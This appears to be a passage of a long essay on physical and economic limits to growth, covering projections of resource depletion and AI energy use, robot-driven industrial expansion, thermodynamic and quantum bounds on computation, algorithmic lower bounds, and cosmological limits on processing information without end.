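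In the "standard run", which continued the trends of the time, the decline came in the twenty-first century. The modellers then tried more optimistic assumptions but, according to Murphy, growth still turned to decline when they combined twice the resources with better technology, aggressive recycling and strict pollution controls. They prevented a collapse only by capping industrial output and holding births equal to deaths from 1975.

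The report also listed how long reserves of various resources would last, using the same kind of formula that reduces 25 billion years of fusion fuel to 1,900 years. In 1972, known reserves of chromium equalled about 420 years of use. If use grew by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and reserves five times as large would last only 154. For gold, the figures were 11 years at constant use, 9 with growth, and 29 with growth and five times the reserves. For oil, they were 31, 20 and 50.

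All three dates for gold and oil have now passed, and companies still extract both. The arithmetic was sound, but "known reserves" means what companies have found and can extract at a profit, and that amount changes with exploration, prices and technology. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for oil resources, a broader category that includes oil nobody can yet extract profitably, equal 173 years of present use. *The Limits to Growth* did not present these numbers as forecasts, and World3 combined all non-renewable resources into one stock. But critics, including the economist Julian Simon, objected more generally that people respond to scarcity by finding more, using less and switching to substitutes. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker told the US Congress in 1973 that population, capital and pollution could grow exponentially in the model, while technology could improve only in separate steps, if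 at all.

Later comparisons with real data have been more favorable to the model. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner found that data for 1970–2000 closely matched the standard run. In 2020 the sustainability analyst Gaya Herrington concluded that the data were still broadly consistent with the report's projections, and that without major changes growth would peak and then decline rapidly by around 2040. A 2023 recalibration using data up to 2022 again produced overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

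These checks are weaker evidence than they appear, because nearly all the data come from years for which the model and its critics both predicted growth. A model can match the growth and still be wrong about the decline. Von Foerster's population curve stayed close to the real totals for decades before it failed. The recalibrated model can be tested soon, since the decline it predicts starts within about a decade. World output was still growing in 2026, and if it is growing at a similar rate in 2040, the standard run will have failed.

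### How fast AI's energy use is growing

Nachtrieb and Smith's most alarming estimate, that Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years, assumes that all energy use grows as fast as that of data centres. Total energy use is growing far more slowly. According to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, which therefore rose by about 1.3%. At that rate, Earth would take about 700 years to reach boiling point.

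Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, 17% more than the year before. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the world total as 28,200 TWh, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of electricity and only about 0.3% of all energy. If they kept growing at 15% a year while all other energy use stayed flat, they would still bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in about 100 years. But their electricity use would have to grow four-million-fold, which is 22 doublings.

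The IEA's forecasts of data centre electricity use in 2030 have changed little. *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report, projected 945 TWh, with growth of about 15% a year from 2024. In April 2026 the projection was 950 TWh. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts it at roughly 1,000 TWh. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity and, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026), double the current level.

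How fast people can build things now limits the growth of data centres. The IEA lists slow grid connections, local opposition, and shortages of gas turbines and of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It thinks these bottlenecks make much faster growth before 2030 less likely, but growth after 2030 could be higher than projected if companies remove them. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves give reasons why 15% may not last, including more expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of human-written text for training AI.

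The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand in 2035 will be only 1–4% higher than otherwise, because most of the extra growth would be in knowledge-intensive services. This estimate covers AI that makes office work more productive, and would be far too low if AI also took over physical production.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, have estimated how fast industry could grow in that case. They call the process an industrial explosion and expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and run more slowly, because building a machine takes longer than copying a program.

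Rapid growth in physical output would begin with AI systems directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise output about tenfold, by making individual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and by moving displaced office workers into manual jobs. This gain would happen only once, and sustained growth would start when robots could do all physical work, including making more robots and the factories they need.

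They make two estimates of how long the number of robots would then take to double. The first starts from American manufacturing, whose machinery and buildings are worth about twice what the sector produces in a year. If all that output went into more factories, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The second estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost at a productive manual worker's wage. The simplest calculation gives five months, and after adjustments the answer is again about a year. Both estimates are rough, and the first leaves out the time it takes to build mines and power stations.

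Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. If nothing stopped it, this process would produce a finite-time singularity after six years.

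One limit on growth is the time a machine needs to copy itself. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines complex enough to rebuild an economy. The other limit is energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and each needed about 100 watts, as a human body does, the planet could support around 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots people have built so far, an increase of 30 doublings.

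With a minimum doubling time of one week, those 30 doublings would still take only about six years. They would take about two and a half years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and about ten years if it doubled after every five. These estimates rely on uncertain averages, and one slow-to-build component could delay everything else. Davidson and Hadshar do not expect raw materials to be the lasting constraint, because a machine with human abilities can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, as the human body does. Today's robots, however, need copper and other mined metals.

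The robots would use about 500 times as much energy as the world does now. If that energy came from fusion instead of sunlight, it would warm Earth by nearly 6 degrees, almost exactly Balbi and Lingam's first threshold. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow as robots run short of energy and materials on Earth, until industry can expand into space.

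## Limits on computing and storing information, and how far away they are

A limit on energy doesn't by itself limit computing, because engineers keep getting more calculations out of each joule, but physics limits those gains too. The Landauer limit sets a minimum amount of heat for every bit a computer erases, the Margolus–Levitin bound caps how many operations per second a given amount of energy can support, and the Bekenstein bound caps how many bits fit into a given space. Today's chips fall short of the Landauer limit by a factor of a few million, and of the other two by far more.

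### The heat from erasing a bit

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. But the basic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference must survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. That raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At temperature T, the computer must give off heat of at least

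kT ln 2

for each bit it erases. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation requires this much energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information do. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because you can recover the input from the output. AND loses information. Its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

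Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, translated from a 2018 article) puts the energy needed to switch one transistor at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is about 3,500 times the Landauer limit. A whole arithmetic operation is further from its limit than a single switch is, because it takes thousands of switchings and the chip also has to move the numbers around.

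### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible operations. One standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, X, Y and Z. It leaves X and Y alone, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. Yet if Z starts at 0, the gate sets it to X AND Y, an operation that normally releases heat.

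A machine made of reversible gates accumulates intermediate results that it can't erase without giving off heat. Bennett's solution was to finish the calculation, copy out the answer, and run every step backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. With this method, the Landauer limit sets no minimum heat per operation.

In practice, computers still give off some heat. Every real computer makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat each time. Reversible machines also need extra memory and extra steps. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones, but concludes that any actual computer will waste some energy.

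### Limits on speed and memory

A computer needs energy to work quickly, even if it wastes none. To carry out an operation, some part of the machine has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

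2E/πħ

operations per second. For one joule, the maximum is 6 × 10³³. Using many processors in parallel doesn't help, because dividing the energy among a thousand of them makes each one a thousand times slower.

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. Mass counts as energy here, by E = mc². For one kilogram and one metre, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits, which is the figure that Sandberg rounds to 10⁴³.

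Reversible computing escapes the Landauer limit because it doesn't erase information, but the Margolus–Levitin and Bekenstein bounds still apply. The Margolus–Levitin bound covers every change from one distinguishable state to another, including reversible changes. The Bekenstein bound limits the number of states a system can be in, and a reversible computer needs more states than an ordinary one because it has to keep its intermediate results.

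### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied these limits to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass were converted to energy for computing, it would have mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 6 × 10³³ operations a second per joule, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, by treating the kilogram as pure radiation and working out how many states the radiation could be in. This is about eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for an object of that size, because only black holes reach the bound. Turning the computer into a black hole would reduce its capacity to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes, because the bound shrinks with the radius and a one-kilogram black hole has a radius of only 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The black hole would also evaporate in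 roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

Nobody could build the one-litre version either. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To remove errors at the highest possible rate, it would have to radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. Even then it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations.

Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter are more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the operations, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Quantum computers already store one bit per atom, but only on a small number of atoms.

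Even these speeds would require almost perfectly reversible computing. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A computer limited to one kilowatt can erase only 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second. That is 27 orders of magnitude below the Margolus–Levitin bound for a kilogram, so engineers would reach the Landauer limit first. How much closer they could get to the Margolus–Levitin bound depends on reversible computing.

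### The universe so far

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, made the same calculation for everything that could have affected us since the Big Bang. Light has had time t to travel, so the relevant volume is about c³t³. If matter has density ρ, it holds ρc² of energy per cubic metre. Multiplying volume by energy density, dividing by ħ for the speed limit and multiplying by the age t gives

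operations so far ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

The number of bits in matter and radiation is about the three-quarters power of this, or 10⁹⁰. Including gravity might raise the total to 10¹²⁰, but Lloyd treats that as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

For comparison, Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate that all the computers ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2001. The figure of 10¹²⁰ is a maximum for the past. It grows with the square of the universe's age as more matter comes into view, so it doesn't limit what computers could do in the future.

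### How far AI could go

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far away the limits are, measured in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it). They call the paper a rough research note, and it leaves out regulation, cost and everything else that might stop progress sooner.

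| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 43 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 20 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, with the Sun's whole output | 9 more | 30 |
| Total | 33 | 110 |

The estimate for chip technology starts from the Landauer limit. A floating-point operation (FLOP), the basic unit of arithmetic in AI, takes in two numbers and puts out one. With 8-bit numbers, it therefore loses at least 8 bits, and Davidson and colleagues allow 10 to cover intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips reached about 10¹³ FLOP per joule in early 2025, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The current way of making chips allows only about two of those orders of magnitude. Takahashi's formula for realistic circuits gives about 24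 lost bits instead of 10, which would lower the ceiling by less than half an order of magnitude.

Takahashi estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10¹⁵ per joule. If that is right, the brain is roughly two orders of magnitude more efficient than early-2025 chips, but still more than four below the ceiling.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the limit on chip production from how much energy AI chips could use. They put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% and suppose it could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or between five and six orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light would add another nine orders of magnitude. The estimate for the Earth is probably too high, because even perfect panels would warm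 the planet by about 10 degrees if they captured that much energy.

These limits apply only to conventional computing. A computer that used the Sun's whole output at the Landauer limit would perform about 10⁴⁶ FLOP a second. The Margolus–Levitin bound allows a single kilogram of matter more than ten thousand times as many elementary operations a second. Davidson and colleagues mention that reversible computing might raise the limit, but don't include it in their total.

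The hardware part of the total could be used up in about 50 years. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, the 37 doublings available on Earth from better and more numerous chips would take about 27 years, and the 30 from the rest of the Sun's output would take another 22. Even a ceiling many orders of magnitude away would then affect people alive today. However, shortages of power and memory make it unlikely that the pace will last that long.

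### The software estimate

The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude for software is the largest in the table and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues start from the computing a human brain does as a person grows up and learns, which they put at 10²⁴ FLOP. They project the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 forward and assume that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP. If a computation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.

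Davidson and colleagues then argue that the brain is far from ideal. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and the brain is a product of evolution, which has no foresight and was limited to living cells. They put the possible improvement at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

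OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Davidson and colleagues' assumption about its training compute looks far too high. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). Even if 100,000 chips each performed 10¹⁶ FLOP a second without a break for 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a tenth of the assumed figure. At a more realistic 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip, the total would be about 10²⁷.

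Anthropic's models apparently needed even less. The company has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that the largest models could still have used more.

The smaller training runs still produced strong models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that a version of GPT-6 ranked first on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with a score of 166. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174.

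With 10²⁷ in place of 10²⁹, the gap between AI and the brain shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. The software estimate falls from 13 orders of magnitude to 11, and the total from 33 to 31, or about 103 doublings. With 10²⁶, the total is 30, or about 100 doublings. The ceiling is the same in each case, but AI systems turned out to be closer to it than Davidson and colleagues expected.

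The range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain is a weaker assumption than the one about GPT-6. The top of that range means that a computer could learn everything an adult knows with 10¹² FLOP, or about a thousandth of a second on a present-day chip. That would allow only 10,000 operations for each of 100 million words. At the middle of the range, training would take 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about ten seconds on one chip. Some of the improvement might instead produce minds far better than ours, for which no such comparison is possible. But nobody has shown that learning can take so little computation, and we know of no law like Landauer's from which to calculate the minimum.

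Even the figure for the brain is uncertain. Spread over 30 years, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a tenth of Takahashi's number. Using that number would shrink the gap between AI and the brain by another order of magnitude. But the Sun's output is well established, so the 33 orders of magnitude combine some very good estimates with one that could easily be wrong by four orders of magnitude in either direction.

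### Proved limits on algorithms

For a few tasks, mathematicians can prove how much better software could get. The most important is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a modern AI system. An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two of them in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He reduced the work for large matrices to about n^2.81 by dividing each matrix into four blocks and repeating the method inside each block.

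By 2024, researchers had lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, since a computer has to produce all n² entries of the answer, and many experts expected it to be exactly 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If any algorithm did better than 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to compress a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

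Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-checkable proof, which passed under two different checking programs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound than by the exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that he never expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

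For n = 10,000, the ordinary method needs 10¹² multiplications. OpenAI's paper gives a minimum of half of n^(9/4), which is 5 × 10⁸, so no exact method can reduce the number by more than a factor of 2,000. An older lower bound of about 2.5n² had already ruled out reductions of more than a factor of 4,000. At this size, the new theorem only halves the maximum saving left open by the older bound, though the difference grows with n. Maier doesn't expect the theorem to change practical computing.

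OpenAI proved a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. Since 1965 programmers have used the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N steps for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N, if each step may add together two earlier values with any weights. With a million samples, the FFT takes roughly 20 steps per sample, and the new minimum is roughly 4.5. Ignoring constants, even a perfect method could therefore reduce the number of steps by only a factor of four or five, so software for this task has been fairly close to its limit since 1965.

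Neither theorem shows how close AI software is to its limits, because both apply only to computing the exact answer to one fixed task. AI systems already work with rounded numbers, and they can skip parts of a calculation that hardly affect the result. More importantly, a better learning method might need fewer matrix multiplications. Most of the 13 orders of magnitude would have to come from improvements of that kind, and no theorem limits those.

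### Limits that turned out not to exist

Two other supposed limits fell in October 2026. For one of them, mathematicians had widely believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps, but OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes slightly fewer. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) finds the result plausible but also "utterly ridiculous", since most of the other results OpenAI released at the time were at least believed to be true beforehand.

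The other was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If they are right, a better method might reduce c, but each added variable would still multiply the work by a constant factor.

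OpenAI's AI found a method that breaks this rule. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in its running time grows like

n × log log n / √(log n),

which becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n increases. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another method, which an internal Claude model discovered and which also counts the solutions.

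The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out an unknown constant, the exponent is still 97% of n at a million variables and 46% of n at 10¹⁰⁰ variables, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat the programs people already use to solve such puzzles.

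Takahashi bases an argument against runaway AI on problems of this kind. If the work doubles with each extra variable, a thousand times more computing power lets you handle only ten more variables, so even enormous growth in hardware helps very little. The refutation hardly weakens this argument for problems of realistic size. It also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, where the best known methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. The problems may still be hard, but anyone who expects them to limit software now needs a different reason.

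### The world's stock of data

The world's capacity to store information has grown more slowly than its computing power. In 2011 Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published a count covering storage media from books and vinyl records to hard disks. They estimated that, assuming the best available compression, people could store 2.6 exabytes (2.6 × 10¹⁸ bytes) in 1986 and 295 exabytes in 2007. Storage capacity therefore grew by about 23% a year, doubling every 40 months. The capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year over the same period, doubling every 18 months.

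The market-research company IDC put the world's storage capacity at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, or about 5 × 10²² bits, and forecast growth of about 19% a year up to 2025. The two counts use different methods, but they suggest that storage has grown at about the same pace for decades.

In 2020, the physicist Melvin Vopson extrapolated such growth to a physical limit. He started from about 10²¹ bits of new data a year and assumed 20% annual growth. At that rate, after about 350 years people would produce more bits each year than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. His starting figure was too low, since IDC's estimate for 2020 was 64 zettabytes, about 500 times as much. Correcting it makes the date only 34 years earlier.

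But IDC estimated that people kept less than 2% of the data they created or copied in 2020 into the following year. The rest, such as video that someone streamed once, took up space only briefly. People could therefore keep producing data even if all storage were full, as long as they had the energy to erase old data.

People would probably build memory only from material they could spare, not from the whole planet. At one bit per atom, five grams would hold everything the world could store in 2020. A million tonnes would hold about 10³⁴ bits, which is 37 doublings away, or about 125 years at Hilbert and López's growth rate. Reading this memory would be harder than finding room for it. At a trillion bits a second, a computer would need more than 3,000 years to read ten grams of it once, so people would need to read enormous numbers of sections at the same time.

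## Whether information processing could go on without end

Computers can reuse their memory, so a limit on storage doesn't by itself limit the total number of calculations. Whether that total could grow forever depends on how much energy will be available over the whole future of the universe and how little energy each calculation can use. Much of the answer depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If its density never changes, a civilisation can process at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Physicists disagree about whether there is any limit if dark energy fades away.

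### Dyson's scheme

The last stars will have cooled in about 10¹⁴ years, and any thinking beings that remain will have to rely on a finite store of energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that a finite store could power infinitely many thoughts if these beings thought more slowly as the universe cooled.

Dyson assumed that thought depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so that a copy could work at any temperature T (in kelvins). A colder copy thinks more slowly, at a rate proportional to T. Each thought also needs less energy, because the minimum heat from erasing a bit (the Landauer limit) is proportional to T. The copy's power use is therefore proportional to T². A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvins. A copy at 3 kelvins would think 100 times more slowly and use 100 times less energy per thought, so it would need about 0.02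 watts.

If the thinker's temperature falls in inverse proportion to the age of the universe, the thinker has the same number of thoughts each time that age doubles. Each doubling lasts twice as long as the one before, but the thinker works at half the speed. The total energy used in each doubling is half that of the one before. If the first doubling takes one unit of energy, all the doublings together take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 units, while the number of thoughts grows without limit.

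The thinker also has to get rid of its heat, which is harder. Dyson showed that a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can radiate heat at a rate at most proportional to the cube of its temperature. When the temperature falls tenfold, the thinker produces one-hundredth as much heat but can radiate only one-thousandth as much. Below some temperature, it can no longer think continuously without warming up. If it stays at that temperature, it uses energy at a constant rate until its supply runs out.

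Dyson's solution was hibernation. A thinker that is awake for a fraction g of the time, but radiates all the time, produces heat at an average rate proportional to gT². This stays within the T³ limit if g falls in step with T. If both fall as 1/t^p, where t is the age of the universe, then

thoughts per second are proportional to 1/t^(2p), and

energy use per second is proportional to 1/t^(3p).

The total of 1/t^s over all future time is infinite if s is 1 or less and finite if s is more than 1. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore allows infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy.

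With Dyson's example value of p = 3/8, the total number of thoughts grows as the fourth root of time, so the universe has to become 16 times older for the total to double. To continue forever, a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

### Why a finite machine might run out of thoughts

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's 1979 scheme fails in any universe that expands forever. They first showed that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter thins out as space expands and the gravity of any collecting machine attracts matter from only a limited region. Dyson had already assumed a finite store of energy, so this doesn't refute him. But the same reasoning also limits the information a civilisation can collect, because information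 thins out in the same way as matter.

Hibernation also requires an alarm clock, which uses energy. No finite machine is perfectly reliable, so the clock will eventually break down while everyone who could repair it is hibernating.

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument rests on the finite number of states a finite machine can be in. To give off heat, a machine has to drop to a state of lower energy, so it would need infinitely many lower states to perform infinitely many heat-producing calculations. Reversible computing avoids this problem because it need not give off heat, but a machine with finite memory still has only finitely many states and must eventually repeat them. A three-bit counter, for example, can run forever, but it has to start again after counting from 0 to 7. Krauss and Starkman doubt that such an "eternal reshuffling of the same data" should count as life.

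Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted that the argument held for digital machines but not for analogue ones. His example was an intelligent cloud of dust grains, borrowed from a science-fiction novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of states open to each grain grows with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. The cloud never gets stuck in a lowest state. When it doubles in size, each grain has about 2.8 times as many states and can store one and a half more bits.

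This answers the argument about states but not the one about alarm clocks. It also assumes that the cloud can keep expanding while all its parts stay in contact, which an accelerating universe may prevent.

### The ceiling if dark energy is constant

The simplest theory of dark energy is Einstein's cosmological constant, under which every cubic metre of space has the same energy forever. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much information a civilisation could process in such a universe.

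Once the expansion rate H settles at a constant value, the space between distant points grows exponentially, and anything farther away than c/H, where c is the speed of light, recedes faster than light. This distance is called the horizon, and nothing now beyond it can ever reach us. At today's expansion rate, it is about 14 billion light years.

To get the most energy, a civilisation would send machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Only radiation from within half the distance to the horizon can reach home, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation would therefore receive 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

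The horizon also gives the universe a minimum temperature. Quantum theory predicts that it fills space with faint radiation at a temperature of

T = ħH/(2πk),

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, but it never falls. A computer can't stay colder than its surroundings without spending energy on refrigeration, so each erased bit costs at least kT ln 2, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the energy supply by this cost gives the limit:

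3.5 × 10⁶⁷ / 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

Dyson's scheme breaks down at the minimum temperature, because the cost of a thought stops falling.

The limit applies to steps that give off heat, such as correcting an error or clearing memory for new data. It doesn't directly cover a perfectly reversible computer, but such a computer would eventually repeat itself. Noyes and Lindesay, in *Scientific Eschatology*, point out that the horizon rules out Dyson's ever-growing analogue memory too. A region with a finite horizon can hold only a finite amount of information, about 4 × 10¹²² bits by their formula, and will eventually return to any earlier arrangement.

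Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. Their figure matches the time it takes to get from a single bit to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, which is 399 doublings at 18 months each. Computers are already well past a single bit. Lloyd estimated that they had performed at most 2 × 10³¹ operations in total by 2001. If each operation counts as one bit, about 295 doublings remained at that point, which would take about 440 years.

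Even 600 years is far too long, because the energy in the calculation is spread over billions of light years and would take billions of years to collect. In 600 years a civilisation can't reach anything more than 600 light years away, so the speed of light would end exponential growth long before the computing limit did. The figure of 10¹²⁰ bits is more useful as a very distant limit on total information processing. In their 1999 paper, Krauss and Starkman estimated that civilisations might last more than 10⁵⁰ years before physics stopped them.

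### If dark energy fades

Both the permanent horizon and the minimum temperature depend on dark energy keeping a constant density. Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The density stays constant if w is exactly −1 and falls as space expands if w is above −1.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), found that Dyson's scheme works for any constant w above −1, even if the expansion keeps accelerating. The horizon then grows, and its temperature falls as 1/t. A thinker following Dyson's scheme cools no faster than 1/√t, so the universe is always cold enough to absorb its heat. They also studied some models in which w changes over time, and found that the scheme works in those where the horizon's temperature falls faster than 1/∛t.

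Freese and Kinney also dispute Krauss and Starkman's argument about states. They reply that new states of lower energy become available as the horizon grows, so a machine might never reach the lowest one. They call this reply speculative, and they are unsure whether a machine with an endless supply of new states counts as finite.

The first signs that dark energy might be changing appeared in 2024, and stronger evidence followed in 2025. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona, mapped 14 million galaxies. When researchers combined these data with observations of exploding stars and of radiation left over from the early universe, the result differed from what constant dark energy would predict by 4.2 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 37,000 tries.

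The evidence for changing dark energy has since weakened. Better calibration of the supernova data has reduced the difference to between 3.2 and 3.4 standard deviations, well short of the 5 that physicists require for a discovery. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) puts this at odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. New data from the South Pole Telescope lower the difference further for some combinations of data, and two of the three main supernova collections now give less than 3 standard deviations (*SPT-3G D1*, 2026). *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) finds 2.7 standard deviations without any supernova data.

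Other results still point towards dark energy changing over time. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reports that a new supernova catalogue adds to the evidence. The final results of another large survey, the Dark Energy Survey, don't quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested that the expansion of the universe isn't accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that conclusion.

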